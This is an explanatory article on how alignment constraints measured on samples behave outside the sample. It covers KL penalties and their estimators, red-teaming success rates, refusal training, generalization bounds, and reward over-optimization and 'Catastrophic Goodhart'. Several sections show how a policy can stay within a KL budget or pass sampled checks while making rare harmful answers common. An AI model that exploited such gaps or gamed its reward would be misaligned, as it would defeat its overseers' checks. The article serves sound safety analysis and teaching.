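# Alignment constraints measured on samples, and how models behave outside the sample

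## What does it mean to constrain a model through samples?

Alignment, in artificial intelligence, is the effort to make a system behave as its developers and users intend. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, much of that effort goes into limiting behavior, such as requiring the model to stay close to an earlier version that people trust or to decline dangerous requests. Nobody can check such a limit on every possible prompt and answer, so developers compute or check it on a finite sample of them. A limit of this sort is called a *sampled constraint*. Theory gives almost no guarantee about prompts and answers outside the sample. In experiments, the constraints often carry over to them in part and sometimes fail badly.

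### Policies, reference models and KL divergence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. The model is therefore a rule that gives each possible answer y a probability π(y | x) for a given prompt x. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, call such a rule a *policy*. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat language models as policies in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. The *reference model*, π_ref, is the earlier model that training is meant to keep the policy close to. It is usually the version that has already learned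 from example answers, and further training starts from it.

The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over answers y drawn from π

The fraction inside the logarithm is the *density ratio*, which is the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's probability of the same answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door and only three answers exist.

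| Answer | Reference model | Policy | Density ratio | Log-ratio | Policy × log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.182 | −0.0912 |
| General explanation | 0.39 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.143 | 0.0644 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 1.609 | 0.0805 |

The last column adds up to 0.0537 nats, which is small for a policy that gives out the instructions five times as often as the reference model. The logarithm compresses the ratio, and the result has a weight of only 0.05 in the average.

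The result also depends on the direction of the comparison. Averaging over answers drawn from the reference model, with the ratio inverted, gives 0.0375 nats instead. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls this version *forward* KL and the one in the table *reverse* KL. Reverse KL, the form commonly used for the penalty, requires fresh answers from the policy under training, whereas forward KL can be computed with answers from the reference model.

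### One form for three constraints

KL penalties, red-teaming and refusal training look like different activities, but each comes down to an average cost over drawn cases:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the prompts, yᵢ₁ to yᵢₘ are the answers to prompt xᵢ, and c is the cost of one prompt-answer pair.

A *KL penalty* penalizes the log-ratio. Training seeks a high average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio, and β sets how strongly moving away from the reference model is penalized. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the penalty is meant to prevent several problems, including degraded language, the exploitation of errors in the reward, and the forgetting of earlier abilities. The divergence can't be computed exactly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers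 of 100 tokens. Engineers instead estimate it from a few answers per prompt (Shah and colleagues used five), with formulas that differ in accuracy. The penalty is optional, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent training recipes that omit it.

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Testers collect a list of prompts, try each one a few times, and have a human or automatic judge score the answers. The cost is 1 if the judge finds a failure and 0 otherwise, so C is the attack success rate. Some testers keep only the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt, which replaces the inner average with a maximum. Red-teaming becomes a constraint when a developer refuses to release a model whose rate is too high. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper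 and colleagues (2026) argue that the rate estimates the probability of success over a distribution of harmful goals, under a stated definition of success. Many studies specify neither the distribution nor the definition. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on identical outputs and found that the choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust.

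*Refusal training* shows the model a finite set of harmful requests, each paired with one written refusal. The loss for each pair is −ln π(yᵢ | xᵢ), the standard loss for learning from examples. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) write it in *The Coverage Principle* as a sum of log-probabilities over a dataset of prompt-answer pairs. If the model gives the written refusal a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. These data are *offline*, meaning fixed before training begins, whereas a KL penalty is computed from *on-policy* answers, which the model generates during training. On-policy answers change as the model changes, so a new habit has a chance of appearing in them, but the written refusals stay the same whatever else the model has started to do.

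### Outside the sampled support

The *support* of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. The *sampled support* is much smaller, containing only the prompts and answers that a training or test procedure drew. A case can be *off-support*, meaning outside the sampled support, in three ways.

A prompt may be of a kind that the sampling procedure never produces. If the procedure draws only English questions for training, it will never produce a request in Zulu or a long session with software tools, no matter how many prompts it draws.

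A sample can also include a prompt but miss some of the possible answers to it. In the locked-door example, the policy gives the step-by-step instructions 5 percent of the time, so five draws all miss them with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent. When that happens, the estimated penalty leaves out the one answer whose probability rose fivefold. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so almost all possible answers are never drawn.

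Finally, an event may belong to the distribution that testers sample and still be too rare to show up. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-outcome model. If the rare outcome has probability p, a dataset of up to 1/p examples has a substantial chance of containing none. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand draws will miss the outcome 37 percent of the time. More sampling helps here, but Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens thousands of times daily, and a test of a thousand queries would almost certainly have missed it. Jones and colleagues distinguish this problem from a shift in the kind of query, because it remains even when test and deployment queries come from the same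 source.

None of these cases is impossible for the model, so "off-support" means unsampled. The last step of the computation in a standard language model, a function called softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are always above zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, always encodes "the" as a single token. The two-token spelling "t" + "he" therefore never occurs in the training data, but the model still gives it some probability. Training also discourages probabilities near zero, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of a word that does occur approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes the result as hedging, with a little probability on every word. However, when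 generating text, many systems cut off the least likely tokens by setting their probabilities to zero.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the KL penalty completely excludes an answer only if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero. A softmax model gives every answer a positive probability unless a cutoff sets some to zero, so without a cutoff the penalty excludes no answer completely.

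Because a yes-or-no test of support gives so little information, theorists use *coverage*, the degree to which data reach the relevant prompts and answers. The strictest version in Song and colleagues, global coverage, requires that the density ratio never exceed a single number C, for any policy and any answer, on prompts that the prompt distribution can produce. In the three-answer example, C is 100, because a policy that always gave the instructions would have a ratio of 1/0.01. With 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers, some answer must have a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, so C is at least 10⁴⁷⁰, which is finite but useless as a bound. Their weaker condition, local coverage, requires a bound only over policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

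Chen and colleagues measure coverage as the share of answers drawn from one model that are at least N times as likely under that model as under another. That share is 5 percent for the policy in the table when N = 5. KL divergence is the mean of the log-ratio of these likelihoods, while the coverage profile describes the tail of the log-ratio, which contains rare and much-amplified answers.

### Guarantee, estimate and tendency

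People support claims about unsampled cases in three quite different ways, and the word "safe" can hide which of them is in play.

A *guarantee* follows by proof from stated assumptions and applies only where they hold. Tang and colleagues prove that a certain training loss has a unique minimum at the ideal policy, the one with the best balance of reward and KL penalty. The theorem covers only prompts in the support of the training distribution. On any other prompt, the policy could do anything without changing the loss. The theorem also uses the exact average loss, whereas real training computes the loss on a finite batch.

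Guarantees about harm also exist, but they may establish a minimum probability of harm rather than a maximum. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt, search for harmful answers and add up the probabilities of those they find. If the classifier labels answers correctly, the true probability of harm on that prompt is at least this total. This proves that a danger exists, but proving that the danger is small would require accounting for all the answers the search never reached.

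A *statistical estimate* describes the distribution that the sample came from, with a stated uncertainty. From the number of failures in n independent draws, a standard method gives an interval that contains the true failure rate with, say, 99 percent confidence. The draws have to come from the distribution of interest, which depends on settings that are easy to overlook. One is temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. Nazeri and colleagues sampled the same model on the same prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful answers at 0.7 but four at 1.0. An interval computed from either set of samples applies to the model at that temperature.

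A *tendency to generalize* is weaker than either, but developers rely on it most in practice. Neural networks represent similar inputs in similar ways, so a model that has learned where "house" occurs will also expect "home" there, in an example from Hewitt and colleagues. For the same reason, a model that has learned to refuse a few thousand requests will probably refuse many similar ones. Experiments can measure how often this happens on the new prompts tested, but they don't provide an error rate for kinds of prompt that nobody has tried. The tendency can also spread bad behavior as readily as good. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on narrowly harmful examples produces broad misbehavior.

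### Many curves through the same points

A problem with one variable shows why the sample cannot settle the matter by itself. Suppose that the data are three points on a straight line: (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x fits them perfectly. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

because the added term vanishes at 0, 1 and 2, whatever the value of c. Elsewhere the curves part. At x = 3 the line gives 3, the curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the curve with c = −1 gives −3. They also differ between the points, at x = 1.5 for example, so closeness to the data is no protection in itself.

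Two learners can both have zero error on the sample and still choose different curves. One that penalizes the quadratic and cubic terms, but not the linear term, chooses c = 0, the straight line. Another might penalize the square of every coefficient equally, which also sounds like a preference for simplicity, but it chooses c = −1/7. Its curve predicts about 2.1 at x = 3, where the line predicts 3, and about −93 at x = 10, where the line predicts 10.

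In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) explains why very flexible models can generalize well, using a similar example of a high-order polynomial with a penalty that rises with the power of each term. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias because it favors some solutions without ruling any out. He also presents a theorem that bounds a model's expected error by its error on the sample plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows and is smaller for models that the preference favors. The bound applies to fresh draws from the same source. If that source yields only the values 0, 1 and 2, every curve above has an expected error of zero, and the theorem does not constrain their values at x = 3.

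Whether language models resemble the polynomials in this respect is partly an empirical question. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that some hypotheses about a model agree on every evaluated case and diverge on the rest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found evidence of such divergence in trained networks. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained sets of networks for vision, medical and language tasks, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines the random steps of training. The networks in a set did about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differed on tests designed to probe them outside it.

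*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports the same sensitivity in small language models. The experiment used two sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models, with ten versions of each size that differ only in the random seed of their original training. The fine-tuning data described invented people, cities and countries, one fact at a time, and the test questions required combining two facts about a person that the model had seen only separately. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 among the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 among the larger ones. An auditor could not have predicted which versions would score higher by inspecting only the fine-tuning data.

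## What does a KL penalty guarantee about prompts and answers that were never sampled?

A proven bound limits how far any answer's probability can move, but it applies to a policy that exactly optimizes the KL-penalized reward on every prompt. Training on samples produces only an approximation of that policy, and on prompts outside the sample the trained model may not approximate it at all. Reinforcement learning had the same gap between theory and practice before anyone applied the penalty to large language models.

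### From the maximum to the average

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots and Atari players by improving a policy in limited steps. They proved a bound that involves every *state*, meaning every situation in which the policy chooses an action. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far. The bound is

new return ≥ estimated return − C · (largest KL between old and new policy at any state)

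where the return is the expected total reward and C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)². Here γ sets the weight of future rewards, and ε is the most by which a single action can be better or worse than the old policy's average action. A policy that maximizes the right-hand side at every step never gets worse.

The theoretical penalty was too large to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the coefficient C is 39,600, so even if the largest KL at any state is 0.001 nats, the penalty lowers the guaranteed return by about 40. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL. Limiting the KL at every state would require one constraint per state, so they instead limited the average KL over the states that the old policy visits, which they called a "heuristic approximation". They estimated that average from samples.

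Replacing the maximum constraint with an average one removed the limit at individual states. An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats can mean 0.01 at every state, or 10 nats at one state in a thousand and none elsewhere. States that the old policy never visits don't count toward the average. In the experiments, the average constraint performed about as well as the maximum, but the scores measured average return, which a large policy change at a rare state would hardly affect.

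Later work recovered part of the guarantee. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses a standard inequality to show that when the average KL is d, the average total variation distance is at most √(d/2). This distance is the most that two policies differ in the probability they assign to any set of actions. An average KL of 0.01 nats therefore allows an average difference of at most about 7 percentage points, which limits how far the expected return can fall. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a similar worst-case guarantee. Both results use the true average KL to bound expected performance, so they don't restore a limit at each state.

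### The exact optimum

The strongest argument for the penalty concerns the policy that training would find if it worked perfectly. For a single prompt, the goal is to maximize

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where r(y) is the reward and the sums run over all answers. Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine:

J = −β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

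π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective is J = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, so π* is the unique optimum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret π_ref as a prior belief and the exponential factor as evidence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, however good the alternatives are.

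In the locked-door example, suppose the reward is 0 for the refusal, 1 for the general explanation and −1 for the step-by-step instructions, and β is 0.5. At the optimum, their probabilities go from 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to 0.172, 0.827 and 0.0004.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a limit on the density ratio of this optimum. If every reward lies between −B and B, the exponential factor lies between e^(−B/β) and e^(B/β). Z is the average of that factor over the reference model's answers, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

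e^(−2B/β) ≤ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ e^(2B/β)

for every answer that the reference model can produce. In the example, no probability can rise or fall by a factor of more than 55. The proof uses no samples. If the policy is optimal on every prompt and the rewards stay within the same limits, it covers every answer to every prompt, including answers that a faulty reward model scores far too highly.

The strength of this protection depends on β. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as in many mathematics tasks, the upper limit is e^(1/β). The table applies this limit to an answer with a reference probability of one in a trillion, using four values of β from training runs by Shah and colleagues.

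| β | Largest possible density ratio | Highest possible probability of the one-in-a-trillion answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 in a trillion |
| 0.3 | 28 | 28 in a trillion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 1 in 45 million |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 1 in 2,000 |

In a separate set of experiments, Shah and colleagues used a β of 0.005, which gives a limit of about 10⁸⁷. The proof still holds at that value but rules out almost nothing. With no penalty, there is no limit of this kind. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the recipes for two recent model families, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. In a recipe for terminal agents that Lambert helped develop, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version left it out.

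The lower limit is a problem for safety because the optimal policy never removes a bad answer that the reference model can give. The step-by-step instructions in the example have the lowest reward, yet the optimal policy still produces them about once in 2,600 answers. Kang notes that the optimal policy keeps some probability on low-reward answers to stay close to the reference. Korbak and colleagues describe a different target that rules out a curse word completely, which no finite reward can do. It multiplies the reference probability by 0 for texts that contain the word and by 1 for all others.

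### Prompts that training never draws

Korbak and colleagues say alignment can fail either because the target distribution is wrong or because training does not reach it. The density-ratio limit is a property of the target distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, is only one approximate optimizer of the objective. Its result also depends on sampling and on how it assigns credit to individual tokens.

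Even with a perfect optimizer, a KL penalty guarantees nothing about unseen prompts. The formula for π* applies to each prompt separately, but the training objective averages only over prompts in the training set. A policy could match the reference model on all 10,000 training prompts, answer every other prompt with the word "approved", and still have an average KL of exactly zero. The average would be zero even if the divergence were computed over all possible answers to each training prompt.

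Any guarantee about a prompt that was never sampled therefore needs another assumption, either about where new prompts come from or about how the network generalizes. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the "approved" policy, because the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts. But this is only a tendency to generalize, with no proven limit.

### Answers that training never draws

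The penalty can also miss a large change on a prompt that training does draw. Suppose the policy gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the reference model gives it once in a trillion. The density ratio is 100 million. The answer's term in the KL divergence is

0.0001 × ln(100,000,000) = 0.0018 nats

If all other answers lose probability in proportion, they lower the KL divergence by 0.0001, to about 0.0017 nats. The harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001, so the chance that it never appears in 10,000 samples is 0.9999^10,000, or 37 percent. When training samples five answers per prompt, as Shah and colleagues did, the chance of drawing it is 0.05 percent each time the prompt is used.

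According to the table above, the exact optimum could give this answer such a high probability at β = 0.05, but not at β = 0.1. The sampled penalty does not distinguish the two cases, because an answer that is never sampled adds nothing to the estimate at any β. Measuring the KL exactly would solve only part of the problem, since 0.0017 nats would fit within almost any KL budget.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples that output. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because other outputs gain probability or because training discourages similar ones. They tested this with a small model, a single prompt ("This man is a") and outputs of at most two tokens, which let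 them compute the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Standard methods cut that probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. A method that trained a second model to find low-reward outputs and then lowered their probability reached a much lower total with almost the same average reward. The setting is tiny, but rare outputs seldom enter the training batch for large models either.

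### What the estimators can miss

Three formulas for estimating the KL divergence from drawn answers are in common use. Write u for π_ref(y)/π(y), the inverse of the density ratio. Then

k1 = −ln u

k2 = ½ (ln u)²

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

The average of k1 over answers from the policy is the true KL divergence, though single values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is generally wrong. k3 is also never negative, and its average is right because the added term u − 1 averages to zero. The table shows all three for the one-in-10,000 answer.

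| Estimator | Value when the harmful answer appears | Value for any other answer | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 18.4 | −0.0001 | 0.0017 |
| k2 | 169.7 | 0.000000005 | 0.0170 |
| k3 | 17.4 | 0.000000005 | 0.0017 |

If the harmful answer never appears in the batch, k1 gives a slightly negative estimate, though the true divergence can't be negative, and k2 and k3 give almost zero. Even an estimator that is correct on average over many batches is little help in a batch without the answer.

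k3 can also miss changes in the opposite direction. Let the reference model give a refusal half the time and the policy only once in a million. The true KL is 0.69 nats. Almost every sample is some other answer, for which k3 is 0.19, and the remaining 0.50 comes from refusals, each with a k3 of about 500,000. Until a refusal turns up, k3 understates the divergence by more than two thirds, whereas k1 is right from the first sample.

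Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found that the k3 estimator can be unreliable in practice. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. The KL divergence was 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the k1 estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 had a standard deviation of 2.54 and averaged only 6.28. They attribute the low average to numerical instability. k3's large spread came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the tuned model rarely did.

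They propose a full-vocabulary estimator instead. At every position in a sampled answer, it computes the exact divergence over all possible next tokens, including those the model did not choose. Its average is correct, it is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. Its standard deviation in the same test was 0.11. In training runs with different values of β, 76 percent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL were trained with this estimator. An earlier study, *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), mentions memory use as a reason to avoid computing over the whole vocabulary. The implementation it examines raises negative estimates to zero instead, which reduces the variance but biases the result.

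The full-vocabulary version is exact at each position it reaches, but it reaches only positions in sampled answers. If the harmful answer differs from the rest in its first token, and the policy has raised the probability of that token, the change shows up in every estimate. Suppose instead that both models begin an answer with "Sure" once in 10,000 times. After "Sure", the policy always gives the harmful answer, while the reference model gives it once in 100 million times. The overall probabilities are the same as before, but the two models now differ only after a token that almost no sample contains, so 10,000 samples again miss the difference 37 percent of the time.

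All these averages assume the answers come from the policy itself. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, applying k3 to tokens from another source still gives a nonnegative number, but that number no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction. Offline preference methods have a version of this problem because they learn from fixed answers.

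### A good estimate with a wrong gradient

Training also needs the *gradient* of the KL divergence, meaning how the divergence changes when the model's parameters change slightly. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that "the gradient of expectation is not the same as the expectation of the gradient". A change in the parameters alters both the log-ratio of each answer and how often the model gives that answer. Software that differentiates an estimate from sampled answers treats those answers as fixed, so it omits the second effect.

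Engineers can differentiate an estimate directly, as a *loss*, or subtract it from the *reward* of the sampled answer, so that training makes heavily penalized answers less likely. To see why the choice matters, suppose that only a refusal and a compliant answer exist, and that the reference model refuses 90 percent of the time but the policy has drifted to 10 percent. The table shows the average rate at which each version of the penalty changes as the policy's refusal probability rises. Training reduces the penalty, so a negative rate means that training pushes the policy back toward refusing.

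| | Average estimate (nats) | Rate of change, used as a loss | Rate of change, used in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 1.76 | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| k1 | 1.76 | 0 | −4.39 |
| k2 | 2.41 | −4.39 | 0 |
| k3 | 1.76 | −8.89 | +4.49 |

k1 has a perfect average and no effect as a loss. k2 has the wrong average and the right gradient as a loss. k3, when placed in the reward, drives the policy further from the reference model. The reason is that k3 is high for any answer whose probability has changed a lot, whether up or down. It is 5.8 for a refusal, which the policy gives too rarely, and only 1.3 for compliance. Training therefore discourages refusals more than compliance.

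*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the general pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward usually comes from a model of human preferences. With fresh answers from the policy, k1 in the reward and k2 as a loss both give the correct average gradient. PPO typically uses k1 in the reward. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses k3 as a loss, which is accurate only near the reference model. When the policy gives an answer far more often than the reference does, the corrective force should grow with the log-ratio, but the force from k3 levels off at 1. For the harmful answer with a density ratio of 100 million, the correct force is 18.4, so even when training samples that answer, k3 applies only about one eighteenth of the correct force.

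Experiments partly confirm this. Liu and colleagues trained a small mathematics model and found that a run with k1 as a loss was almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty. k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did. Shah and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Using k1 as a loss made several runs unstable, which is plausible because its gradient averages zero and adds only noise. Using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. Training was stable in the other two setups, k1 in the reward and k3 as a loss.

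Using k1 in the reward scored higher than the other stable option. For Qwen at a β of 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the advantage was 16 percent on mathematics and under 4 percent on the sciences. These scores measure accuracy, so they do not show whether either model stayed closer to its reference on new subjects.

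Some token-by-token implementations also compute only part of the gradient, because they ignore how an early token affects the positions that follow (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) restores the missing part by multiplying k3 by a factor that leaves its value unchanged, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. The second paper also notes that k2 becomes biased when the answers come from an older copy of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. Correcting for the age of the answers can remove this bias, but it adds noise when answers are long. None of these repairs extends the penalty to prompts outside the training set.

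### What a generalization bound assumes about new prompts

The theorem that Wilson presents is an example of a *generalization bound*. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive one for KL-penalized training. It allows for a common engineering step that clips each log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ. For a policy chosen independently of the sample, with n prompts, m answers per prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error in the average penalized reward is at most

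(1 + 2βτ) · [√(ln(4/α) / 2n) + √(ln(4/α) / 2nm)]

except with probability α. For a policy that training has fitted to the sample, they use further methods from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes.

The bound's central assumption is that the sampled prompts are drawn independently from a distribution ρ and that the policy will later be judged on prompts from the same ρ. It therefore covers new prompts drawn from ρ, but not prompts from other distributions.

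Within that source, the bound controls an average. With 10,000 prompts, five answers each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.064. Unlimited answers to the same prompts would reduce it only to 0.044, because the first term depends only on the number of prompts. The harmful answer with a density ratio of 100 million changes the average penalized reward by less than 0.0002, even if it occurs at the same rate on every prompt. This change is too small, relative to the margin, to distinguish a policy that gives the answer from one that doesn't. Clipping hides the change further by recording the answer's log-ratio as 10 instead of 18.4, and more data do not remove that error.

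Tang, Chen and He also bound the error from a reward model trained on other prompts and answers. This part of the bound multiplies the reward model's typical error on its own training data by a coverage coefficient, which has one factor for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in answers. The answer factor is the square root of the average squared density ratio under the reference model, on the worst prompt. It is 1 for a policy identical to the reference and about 100 for the policy with the harmful answer, although that policy's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.0017 nats. A typical reward error of 0.05 would then give a bound of 5, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. The prompt factor compares how often each prompt occurs in ρ and in the reward model's training data. If ρ includes a kind of prompt that the source of the training data could never produce, the factor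 is infinite and the theorem gives no bound.

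## Can a policy stay within its KL budget and still do what the trusted model never would?

Yes, it can, even when the KL divergence is measured exactly. A KL budget limits the average log-ratio over a whole answer or episode, so a policy can use most of the budget on one kind of behavior. If the reference model gives that behavior any probability, the budget may be large enough to make it common.

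### The bound on a single event

Take any set of answers, such as all those that contain working malware. Let p be its total probability under the reference model and q its total probability under the policy. Sorting answers into two groups, inside the set and outside it, throws information away, and throwing information away can't increase a KL divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies this rule, the data processing inequality, to correct and incorrect solutions of mathematics problems. For a budget of K nats it gives

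K ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

The right-hand side equals q ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. That entropy is at most ln 2, its value for a fair coin. Therefore

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

For an event with a reference probability of one in a billion, ln(1/p) is 20.7. The table compares this simple bound with the exact maximum, found by solving the first inequality numerically.

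| KL budget (nats) | Simple bound on q | Exact maximum of q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 97% |

A policy can reach the values in the last column by multiplying the probability of every answer in the set by the same factor and scaling down the probabilities of all other answers. At 0.1 nats, that factor is about 7 million.

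The simple bound is loose for small budgets because ln 2 dominates it. A lemma in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), K ≥ q ln(q/p) − q, is much tighter there and also gives 0.7 percent at 0.1 nats. It implies that if the budget is no larger than q, the policy can make the event at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the trusted model does. A developer would need a budget as small as 0.0001 nats to apply that limit to everything the policy does at least once in 10,000 answers.

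### Reward over-optimization

Training doesn't push a policy to use its KL budget on a rare event unless the reward favors that event. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is a *proxy* for what people want, and it contains errors. *Over-optimization* occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 with a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold reward first grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, then declined. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model degrade in a similar way at high KL budgets.

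Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large a budget the preference data can support. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses, and a share s of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy with a budget of K can then gain more than

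σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2sM)})

on average over the reference model. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. Even if every response is relevant to every prompt, the logarithm is only 13.3, so a budget above 13.3 nats can't raise the limit and invites over-optimization. Doubling the data adds just 0.7 nats. They tested the formula with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

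A developer who followed this rule would choose the budget for average performance. With a budget of 13.3 nats, an event that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the trusted model could have a 67 percent probability under the policy.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe an extreme case in which the proxy reward grows without limit, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, and the true value of the answers is no higher than before training.

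They write the proxy reward as true value plus error. The result depends on how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function e^(−ax) with a > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

The proof constructs a policy that produces errors larger than a threshold t with probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Those errors add at least c to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The table gives the KL divergence for c = 100 under two reference distributions, a heavy-tailed one where an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and a light-tailed one where that probability is e^(−t).

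| Threshold t | Policy's probability of a larger error | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 | 99.9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0031 | 100.0 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000045 | 100.0 |

As t grows, the policy needs to produce the large errors less often. With a heavy tail, the log-ratio for those errors rises so slowly that their contribution to the KL divergence vanishes. With the light tail, the log-ratio rises in proportion to t, which offsets the lower frequency of the errors and keeps their contribution from vanishing.

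If true value is light-tailed under the reference model, its average approaches the reference model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero, even as the proxy score rises. The resulting policy matches the reference model almost all the time, but on rare occasions gives an answer with an enormous, undeserved proxy score.

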